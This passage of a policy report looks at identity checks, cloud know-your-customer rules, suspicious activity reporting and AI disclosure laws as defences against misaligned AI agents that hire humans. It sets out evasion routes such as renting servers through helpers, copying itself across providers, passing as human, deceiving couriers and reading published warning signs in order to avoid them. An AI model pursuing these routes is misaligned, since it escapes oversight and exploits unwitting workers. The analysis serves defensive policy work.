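Enrolment would become hard to avoid only if most merchants and platforms required it, and they are far from doing so. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (PYMNTS, 2026) found in June that ways of verifying agents had not kept up with interest in using them. Visa reported live purchases by agents in Europe in July, with more than 30 banks taking part. But in November, Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and others were still piloting know-your-agent controls, according to *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly,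 2026).

### Companies for AI agents

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want the law to require something like enrolment. In *How to Count AIs*, they propose doing this through legal entities for AI agents called algorithmic corporations, or A-corps. People would own an A-corp, AI systems would run it, and it could sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, which many American states do not require for ordinary limited liability companies.

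A public registry would store each A-corp's public keys. The AI system that manages the A-corp would hold the secret key and could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to spend up to $100. A gig platform receiving an order could check the signature and the limit against the registry in a fraction of a second. An order above the limit would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the card's limit. Each signed action would also be traceable to the A-corp and its owner.

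The trail gives a victim someone to sue, although the owner would normally lose no more than their stake in the A-corp. Courts could make the owner pay more if they had used the A-corp as a front for fraud or left it without enough money. *How to Count AIs* also aims to deter the AI systems themselves. They need money and computing power to pursue whatever goal they have, so they have a reason to avoid harms for which a court would take the A-corp's assets. This could deter a misaligned system that doesn't care about the law, but not one that expects to get what it wants before any court can act.

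Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect some agents to join voluntarily, since a landlord or cloud provider would rather deal with a customer it can sue. They give four reasons why this won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to choose whom to deal with. A deceptive agent may present false credentials. Some businesses, such as sellers of illegal goods, prefer anonymous customers. Others would rather not ask, because checks cost money and a firm that never checked can claim ignorance. The last two reasons describe companies acting as accomplices and as wilfully blind helpers.

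They therefore think that the law should eventually require agents to register before they take significant actions in public, and require businesses and platforms to verify them. Firms that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that run partly on software, which sets some precedent for new kinds of company.

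The mandate would require platforms to ask AI agents for credentials, but it would add no checks for people who act for themselves, so an agent could avoid the requirement by passing as a person. A misaligned AI could also persuade a committed helper to register as the owner of an A-corp, which would give the AI a valid credential. Mandatory registration would probably do more to make honest agents accountable than to keep dishonest ones out, unless checks on human customers also became stricter.

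### Renting a computer

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an influential case for KYC in cloud computing in their 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to know who was training the most powerful AI models and to stop foreign companies from getting round chip export controls by renting the chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, which is easier than recalling an exported chip. Egan and Heim proposed applying the checks only above a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers. An escaped AI system looking for a server would be a much smaller customer than the AI developers the scheme was meant for.

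The US government had become interested earlier because of hackers. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains that Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers so that their attacks appeared to come from inside the country, where the National Security Agency may not monitor networks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write customer identification rules for cloud providers, according to the law firm Steptoe.

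Three years later, the department proposed rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud providers would have to verify their foreign customers. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), they and their foreign resellers would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer. Providers would report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department could block or restrict customers it suspected of malicious activity, according to the law firm WSGR.

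Industry groups objected to the rule. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) said the government had not clearly shown how the rule would be effective, and warned that it could damage foreign customers' trust in American providers. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure firms, argued that the definition of a covered service made little sense and that providers could not tell what a compliant programme would involve.

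The consultation closed on 29 April 2024 and the rule then stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on model training, but his own 2021 order remained in force.

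In November 2026 the Commerce Department turned to export controls to regulate cloud computing. Since 2009 it had held that these controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

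The November rule introduces a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also covers services bought through intermediaries, so firms may have to find out who their customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) discusses the contracts this would require. Firms should ask the same question about someone who rents a server for an AI system, but the rule requires it only to establish where a company is based.

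### How much computing power would the rules catch?

The November rule applies above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores

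1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold equals about 760 such chips. Many capable models that anyone can download will run on a single server with eight of them, which is about 1% of the threshold.

The threshold for reporting AI training under the 2024 proposal would have been even higher. The department left the technical details for later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, but Biden's order had set a provisional figure of 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their top speed would take almost five months to perform that many. Running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. A model that performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word or part of a word it writes, and writes 1,000 of these per second, would need about 16,000 years to reach 10²⁶. Even then, the proposal would not have required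 a report, because it covered only training.

But the proposal's identity check had no minimum size. The table compares what each rule would catch if the provider were American.

| Purchase | 2024 proposal: identity check | 2024 proposal: training report | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American rents one eight-chip server | No | No | No |
| A Canadian rents the same server | Yes | No | No |
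| A Canadian company trains a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes | Only for a large enough training run | Yes |

A misaligned AI whose only goal is to keep running would probably make the smallest of these purchases, through an American helper if it had one. It could also rent ten servers from ten providers, since separate copies don't need to share a data centre. A threshold low enough to cover the rental of a single server would also cover a huge number of ordinary businesses and researchers.

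India went further in 2022, when its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers and virtual private network (VPN) services to record customers' validated names and addresses and their reasons for hiring the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. The rule applies to purchases of any size. Several VPN companies removed their servers from India in response, so some of the activity moved to places with weaker rules. China also requires real-name registration for many internet services, and its large cloud companies ask customers for identification. A misaligned AI can rent a server in almost any country, so a strict rule in one country may only lead it to rent in another.

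### Do identity checks reduce crime?

The best test of whether firms check identities is *Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms that form companies for clients. International standards required the firms to identify their customers. Of those that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for no identity document. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Mentioning the standards did not make firms more likely to comply, and offering extra money to avoid them made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

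This experiment closely matches what an AI agent could do, because the firms received an email from a stranger they would never meet. Some countries have tightened their rules since then, but the United States now exempts companies formed there from reporting their owners to the federal government, as *How to Count AIs* notes. A company still needs a bank account, and the bank will ask who is behind the company, so an AI system could not do much with a company registration alone.

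*Global Shell Games* measured whether firms check, but did not measure whether checks reduce crime. The evidence on that is weaker, and it is discouraging. From 2016 the US Treasury required title insurers in some areas to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi compared these areas with others and found no clear effect on such purchases. They suspected that weak enforcement was a reason, so stricter checks might have done better.

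Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. He based this on the money that authorities recover, so the estimate leaves out any criminals who were deterred by banks' identity checks.

Criminals also invent customers using synthetic identities, which combine real details, such as a child's social security number, with a false name and date of birth. In 2019 the Federal Reserve cited an estimate that ordinary fraud models missed 85% to 95% of likely synthetic identities. That may be too high, because the estimate came from ID Analytics, which sold fraud detection. American banks can now ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, number and date of birth match, which should expose many invented people but not real people who lend their own details.

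The price of verified accounts is better evidence that the checks have some effect. The client on RentAHuman who offered $150 for each verified financial account would not have done so if such accounts were easy to open. That price would hardly stop an AI system that needs only one account, but a hundred accounts would cost $15,000 and require up to a hundred people willing to lend their names, any of whom might tell someone about the arrangement.

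### Which helpers are stopped, and which are only recorded?

Payment and cloud checks can stop an AI system that is trying to manage without a human helper, but a person helping one can usually pass them. Even an unwitting helper will pass, as he does on a gig platform, but the record of his name is still useful because he has little reason to hide anything from investigators and can show them the messages he received.

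A bank or cloud provider could try to deter wilfully blind helpers by asking every new customer to state in writing whether anyone else will use the account. Some people would turn down the money rather than lie.

Sympathetic and committed helpers may be more willing to answer such a question falsely, and some of them won't mind if investigators identify them. Someone who thinks it cruel to delete an AI system may be proud to have sheltered it. For these helpers, the checks do little except create a record that investigators can use later, and it may go unread unless something else draws attention to the account, such as a suspicious activity report from the bank.

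That record is more useful at a cloud provider than at a bank. If investigators trace the courier's $40, they find the person whose account it came from, and the AI system can look for another account. If they trace a server, they may find the AI system itself, and the provider can switch it off and preserve its files as evidence. They would have to act quickly, because the system could copy itself to another provider first. But it would need another name for each new provider that asked for identification.

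## Would a duty to report suspicious activity catch AI-directed work?

A bank that suspects a customer of a crime must file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities, and it may not tell the customer about the report. Legislators could give gig platforms and cloud providers a similar duty. A platform with a suspicious client would then have to report what it knew, even if it could not tell whether the client was a fraudster or a misaligned AI. But the duty would achieve little if most reports concerned harmless jobs or if nobody read them.

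### How a suspicious activity report works

In the United States the duty covers banks, casinos, insurers, securities brokers, money transmitters and several other kinds of financial firm. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a firm must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if, for example, it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transaction to evade reporting rules. Another criterion covers transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose and that the bank can't explain after looking into them, so a bank doesn't have to know which crime may be involved.

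The firm has 30 days to file after it notices the suspicious facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the violation is ongoing, rules from the FDIC, the deposit insurer, also require a bank to phone law enforcement immediately. FinCEN forbids firms to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it. Federal law shields firms from lawsuits over their reports, although the law firm Gunster warns in *SAR filers beware* that this immunity is not absolute.

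The British duty covers banks, accountants, lawyers, estate agents and other regulated businesses. According to the accountants' body AAT, they must report knowledge or suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing to the National Crime Agency's UK Financial Intelligence Unit. The duty has no general minimum amount. The law also restricts what firms may tell the customer and protects firms that report in good faith.

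A British firm, such as a bank, that suspects money is criminal can also request a "defence against money laundering" before moving it, and must then wait for an answer or for a deadline to pass. The agency received 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Decisions took 2.8 days on average, and the requests kept £382.6 million from suspects, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Such a request can stop a payment, which an American report filed weeks later usually can't.

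Neither the American nor the British duty would catch a $40 payment from an AI agent to a courier. The sum is far below the American threshold, and in Britain the suspicion normally has to concern the proceeds of crime. If a misaligned AI pays with money it earned legally, the bank may have nothing to report, regardless of what the parcel contains.

### Who reads the reports?

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). British firms filed 866,616 in the year to March 2025, and the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* attribute about 85% of them to banks.

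Nobody could read all of these reports closely. In Britain, the National Crime Agency sends the most sensitive ones to the relevant investigators and makes most of the others available to police. The American reports go into a database that 464 agencies can search directly. Some federal agencies also have the data in their own systems, where they ran more than 61 million searches in 2025.

Investigators mostly use the database to look up people they already suspect. The US tax authority's criminal investigators searched it in 94% of their cases in 2025. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main subject appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. Roughly 10% of all investigations began with a SAR. Critics at the Cato Institute (2026) say that the share has fallen four years in a row. The 88.6% may also overstate how much the reports helped,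 because the database includes over 20 million reports a year on cash transactions above $10,000, most of them presumably innocent.

Searching reports by name would work less well for AI-directed work than it does for financial crime. A detective who suspects a drug dealer can search for the dealer's name, but a misaligned AI has no name to search for. The names in the reports would belong to its helpers, many of whom would be innocent.

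It is hard to say how useful suspicious activity reports (SARs) are even for ordinary crime. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that American law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports helped. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations, and the Justice Department has since closed the task force that was building a shared database. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of users who search the data said they find it valuable. But GAO found that only 2% to 10% of people answered the surveys from 2018 to 2022, and people who find the data useful are probably more likely to answer.

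British evidence is a little better. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* linked SARs to asset recovery records and found that SARs had assisted in £230.4 million of asset denials in the year ending 2023, 36% of the total. That shows investigators use SARs, but not how much they would have recovered without them.

The reports are also expensive. GAO examined 11 banks and estimated that complying with American anti-money-laundering law cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and under 1% at each of the three largest. Reporting accounted for 28% of compliance costs on average. A three-person company like RentAHuman would find it hard to spare anyone for this work. The government also has to protect the data in the reports, and in February 2026 the Treasury's inspector general found deficiencies in how FinCEN manages access to it, according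 to Orrick's *Treasury’s OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026).

The US government has recently tried to reduce low-value reporting. Under FinCEN's October 2025 guidance, firms need not report a transaction merely because it is close to $10,000, review a customer again after every report, or document each decision not to file. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* reports that a Treasury official said suspicious activity reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise".

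In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge firms more by whether their anti-money-laundering programmes work. FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) reports that the proposal would not change the rules on suspicious activity reports or require agencies to disclose more about how they use the reports. It was still a proposal when FinCEN's director testified to Congress that July, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director’s Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026).

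### Crying wolf

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) explained why a reporting duty tends to produce too many reports. The paper models a bank that can pay to monitor a transaction and then decides whether to report it. The government investigates and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but it never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

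Takáts assumes that the bank can never be certain, because its monitoring yields only a high or a low warning signal, and either may be wrong. He also assumes that the government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and that nobody can check this later.

Let α be the share of transactions that are laundering, and δ the chance that the signal is right. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is

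β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

The bank will still report the transaction if the expected fine exceeds the cost of a report:

β₀ × I × F > c

Here I is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, F is the fine, and c is the cost of reporting.

As an invented example, suppose 1% of transactions are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, and the government uncovers 1% of the laundering that nobody reports. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is only 0.11%, but if a report costs $100, a fine above about $8.9 million will still make the bank report everything. If monitoring costs $50 per transaction, a fine below about $676,000 won't make the bank monitor properly. The fine has to fall between these two figures.

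When the bank reports everything, the reports contain no information. In the model, the government then catches no more laundering than if the bank had done nothing, and the bank has wasted money on monitoring and paperwork.

Takáts's main remedy is to lower the fines. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, to discourage weak ones, and a "safe harbour" that would temporarily protect banks with a good reporting record from fines. In his model, fines should also fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate a more harmful crime harder and the same fine will then put more pressure on the bank. Legislators worried about misaligned AI would probably set very high penalties instead.

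The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that American banks filed more and more suspicious activity reports from 1996 to 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. Fines rose over this period, and FinCEN complained that banks were filing defensively. But prosecutors' priorities also changed, especially after the attacks of September 2001, so useless reports may not have caused the fall in prosecutions.

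*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure on firms can therefore improve reporting, at least where it starts from a low level. An inspector can also look at how a bank reaches its decisions, whereas the fines in Takáts's model punish only missed cases.

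The assumption that a report conveys only a yes or no is also less realistic than it was in 2006, because software can now read and rank the written explanations in millions of SARs. Weak reports would then do less damage, although the software, like Project Hertha's models, would lack training examples of confirmed work for a misaligned AI.

### Ninety real alerts among 100,000

Over-reporting would be a problem even without fines, because harmful AI-directed tasks are presumably very rare. Suppose that gig platforms handle 10 million tasks, 100 of which serve a harmful AI, and that a detector catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 harmful tasks and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.09% of its alerts would be correct.

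In general, if π is the share of tasks that are harmful, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.0081% | 810 | 90 | 10% |
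| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

For one alert in ten to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless task in 12,300. The screening rules tried on RentAHuman's listings wrongly flagged one in 252, about 49 times that rate.

Catching more of the harmful tasks would hardly reduce the share of false alerts. Even if a detector caught all 100, 99.9% of its alerts would still be false if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

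People could still review the alerts, though. At ten minutes each, about ten people could check 100,000 in a year. If they recognised 80% of the real cases and wrongly passed on 1% of the false ones, the authorities would receive about 1,070 reports, of which 72, or almost 7%, would be real. This assumes that the reviewers get information the detector did not have, for instance by phoning the client. A reviewer who only reads the same listing will tend to make the same mistakes as the detector.

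A much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be correct where misbehaviour is more common. In AISI's cybersecurity test, where agents overstepped the rules in 10 of 122 runs, the detector would catch nine of the ten and raise about one false alarm. Ordinary use, with the developers' misuse filters on, would produce far fewer cases. But a developer can check what its agent was trying to do, while a gig platform sees only the resulting job.

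### Duties that already exist

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

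Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must also let the public report critical safety incidents, so a courier could in principle file a report.

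Both laws are mainly about serious harm. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent's lie to a courier about a parcel would probably not meet either definition. These offices could receive reports about AI-directed work, but the laws don't require developers to report anything until something much worse has happened.

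Some online services also have reporting duties that apply whether or not an AI is involved. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which include online marketplaces and cloud providers, to tell the police promptly when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This would cover a listing for an arsonist but not one for a courier, because a request for a courier does not by itself suggest such a crime.

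The EU's regulation on chemicals used to make explosives may contain the closest existing equivalent of a SAR for physical tasks. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The warning signs include a buyer who is vague about the intended use, refuses to prove their identity or insists on an unusual way of paying. An AI agent's courier might well show some of these signs, since he may not know what the chemicals are for. The duty is manageable because it covers only a short list of chemicals, and there is no such list for errands in general.

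Proposals have gone somewhat further. The stalled American cloud rule would require reports on model training, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes incident reporting as one of the systems society should build to deal with agents.

### What a duty on platforms might look like

A duty modelled on SARs would need to specify who must report, what signs should prompt a report, and who receives it. The first two columns of the table below are hypothetical, and the last shows where each report could go under existing arrangements.

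| Who would report | What they might notice | Where a report could go now |
|---|---|---|
| Gig platform | A client who hides whom the work is for and sends many workers' parcels to one address | Police |
| Bank or payment firm | An account that somebody else seems to operate, with transfers the customer can't explain | FinCEN or the UK Financial Intelligence Unit |
| Cloud provider | A customer who can't say what a rented server is doing | Police |
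| AI developer | Logs in which a model recruits people without instructions to do so | The AI Office or California's emergency office, if the incident is serious enough |
| Hired worker | A client whose explanations keep changing | The platform or the police |

The table omits the use of an AI agent because it would be a poor warning sign. The Treasury has not raised the $10,000 threshold for reports on cash transactions since 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have removed at least 90% of the reports each year. A duty to report every job that an AI agent posts could also produce reports that agencies rarely access, and much sooner, since agents are becoming a normal way to book things.

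Combinations of signs would be more useful than single signs, especially if platforms could link jobs through pooled records. But a misaligned AI could read the published list of signs and avoid them. American law leaves the meaning of "suspicious" vague partly to prevent this kind of evasion, according to Takáts, though vague rules combined with heavy fines also encourage firms to report everything.

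A duty to report AI-directed work would need different secrecy rules from the ones banks follow. Banks keep suspicious activity reports secret so that criminals don't destroy evidence or run. But if a gig platform suspects that a worker is an unwitting helper, the most useful thing it can do is warn him, so a ban on telling anyone involved would protect the AI instead of the worker. Whether to warn the client is a harder question, because an honest user may be able to stop their own agent, but an agent that reads the user's email might see the warning first and delete it.

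The recipient of a report would also have to be able to act on it. A police force that receives a report about a strange parcel client cannot tell whether an AI system wrote the messages, or which one. The developer might be able to match the messages to its logs and shut the agent down, but only if its model was involved and the developer, rather than the user, runs it. A reporting office would therefore need a quick way to contact developers, and would have to remove details about workers that the developers did not need. If someone has downloaded a model and runs it privately, the cloud provider may be the only firm worth contacting.

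Workers may be the best source of reports. They can notice things that a listing doesn't show, as the GitHub maintainer did with the agent's code, and people who report something have already decided that it seems wrong. FinCEN has a separate Rapid Response Program to recover money that individuals and businesses have lost to online fraud. In fiscal year 2025, it received reports of $362.6 million in stolen money, and its partners froze half of that amount. Those victims knew they had lost money, but a courier who is paid on time may see nothing to report.

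A worker who becomes suspicious may also fear that reporting the job will get him into trouble or lose him his account, and such closures harm innocent people too. Legislators could give workers the same protection from lawsuits that banks have, and platforms could promise not to penalise them for reporting a job they had already started. This would mostly encourage reports from unwitting helpers, and perhaps from wilfully blind ones who have begun to worry. Somebody who wants the AI to succeed won't report it, and will answer the platform's questions in whatever way attracts the least attention.

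## Do disclosure laws tell people when an AI is instructing them?

Disclosure laws require someone to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Legislators wrote most of these laws for shoppers, voters and users of companion chatbots. A courier who works for an AI agent doesn't belong to any of these groups, and it isn't immediately clear whether any of the laws gives him a right to know that his client is an AI.

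### Six laws compared

California adopted its bot law in 2018, partly to prevent automated Twitter accounts from interfering in elections, according to Steptoe's *No Bots About It*. The broadest law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Its first paragraph covers AI systems that interact directly with people, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026)). Within Article 50, it delayed only the rule on marking AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS).

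| Law | Who must disclose | When | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2018) | Anyone who uses a bot online | If they mean to deceive someone in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote | None listed in the main provision | None of its own; general unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use | At the first interaction with a person | Obvious cases; authorised police work; systems built only for research | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower of the two for small firms) |
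| Utah (2025) | Businesses dealing with consumers; licensed professionals | When a consumer clearly asks; for professionals, at the start of high-risk conversations | Safe harbour if the AI identifies itself from the start and throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine (2025) | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with a consumer | If a reasonable consumer could take it for a human | None listed | Counts as an unfair trade practice |
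| Connecticut, hiring rule (from October 2027) | A company that uses an automated tool for decisions such as hiring | When the tool interacts with an employee or applicant | Obvious cases | Attorney general can sue; companies may get 60 days to fix early violations |
| California AB 1609 (from January 2027) | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | If a customer could take a service chatbot for a human | Hospitals, credit reporting agencies and some utilities | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation |

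Many newer American laws are narrower still. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Several of these laws concern companion chatbots, and California's excludes bots used only for customer service or business operations, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

### Hiring a courier

Suppose an AI agent hires a courier through its user's account on an ordinary gig platform. It signs its messages with the user's name and never mentions that it is an AI. It wants the parcel for a purpose the user doesn't know about.

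California's bot law covers deception meant to bring about a sale, and the courier is selling a service. But the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies to a person who uses a bot with the intent to mislead, and this user didn't intend to mislead anybody. The account also may not be a bot. The California Legislature's *California § 17940* (2018) defines a bot as an account on which people are responsible for practically none of the actions, and this user may book a cleaner through the same account every week.

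The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) protect consumers, but a courier hired by an AI agent is the seller. AB 1609 has the same limitation because it protects the customers of large companies (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026)). Utah's approach would also require the courier to make a "clear and unambiguous request", and the TaskRabbit freelancer asked only jokingly whether the customer was a robot.

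Connecticut's law comes closest to treating an AI as an employer. A company there will have to tell job applicants that they are interacting with an automated tool, what decision it will influence and how to contact the company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Some applicants to Andon Labs' shop did not realise that an AI was interviewing them. The company would have had to tell them if it had opened the shop in Connecticut after October 2027. An agent that picks one courier out of thirty by their ratings arguably makes the same kind of decision. But couriers on gig platforms usually work as independent contractors, so they may not count as employees or applicants. The rule also excludes decisions that change someone's tasks only slightly, which could exempt most instructions given after hiring.

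California's new "No Robo Bosses Act" doesn't fill this gap because it assumes a human employer who can review an automated system's decisions. From July 2027, it will stop employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire someone, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that clearly covers the courier. The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts should disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to disclose this wherever it is reasonably likely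 to be dealing with a person. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, though, and the EU's Court of Justice could read Article 50 more narrowly.

The duty to name the person behind the agent could help a courier more than the disclosure that the agent is an AI. He could phone that person and might learn that they knew nothing about the parcel. But a courier who doesn't phone may trust the errand more because a real person's name is attached to it, even if that person never approved it.

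Article 50 also has gaps that a misaligned AI could fall through:

- If a helper passes on the AI's instructions in his own messages, the courier is no longer interacting directly with the AI, so the provider has no duty to inform him.
- Article 50 covers AI systems but not the models inside them. A developer that only publishes a model for download does not have to build in disclosure. The duty passes to whoever turns the model into an agent, possibly a hobbyist who has never heard of it.
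- Unauthorised use in the EU does not by itself create a duty for a foreign provider that never offered its system there. This could exempt the developer of an escaped system that hires a courier in Berlin.

A provider might argue that no disclosure is necessary on RentAHuman because everyone knows the site is for AI agents. That argument would probably fail, because people can post jobs there too, and the European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left".

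### Can people tell without being told?

Couriers would have little need for disclosure laws if they could recognise an AI by themselves. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat by text for five minutes with two partners at once, one human and one AI, and then decide which was the human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

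Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 scored only 36%, so an agent with an ordinary prompt might have been easier to spot, at least in 2025. But AISI's test has since shown that an agent can invent human identities without being told to. The participants also had advantages over a courier, because they knew that one of their two partners was an AI and their only task was to find it. A courier usually exchanges a few lines about an address and has no reason to wonder whether the other party is human. In the WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, even a week of conversation did not help most volunteers recognise the AI.

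### What disclosure changes

The largest effect comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment in which Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to receive a loan offer by phone from either a human or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when it did not reveal itself, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it did so at the start of the call. Customers became curt and thought the bot knew less. Revealing it later in the call reduced sales less, which supports the EU's requirement to disclose at the first interaction. A label that a courier sees only after accepting the job will probably have less effect.

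*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019) offers similar evidence. Participants repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the researchers told the partners they were playing a bot. The partners remained reluctant to cooperate throughout the game, even though the bots kept behaving cooperatively.

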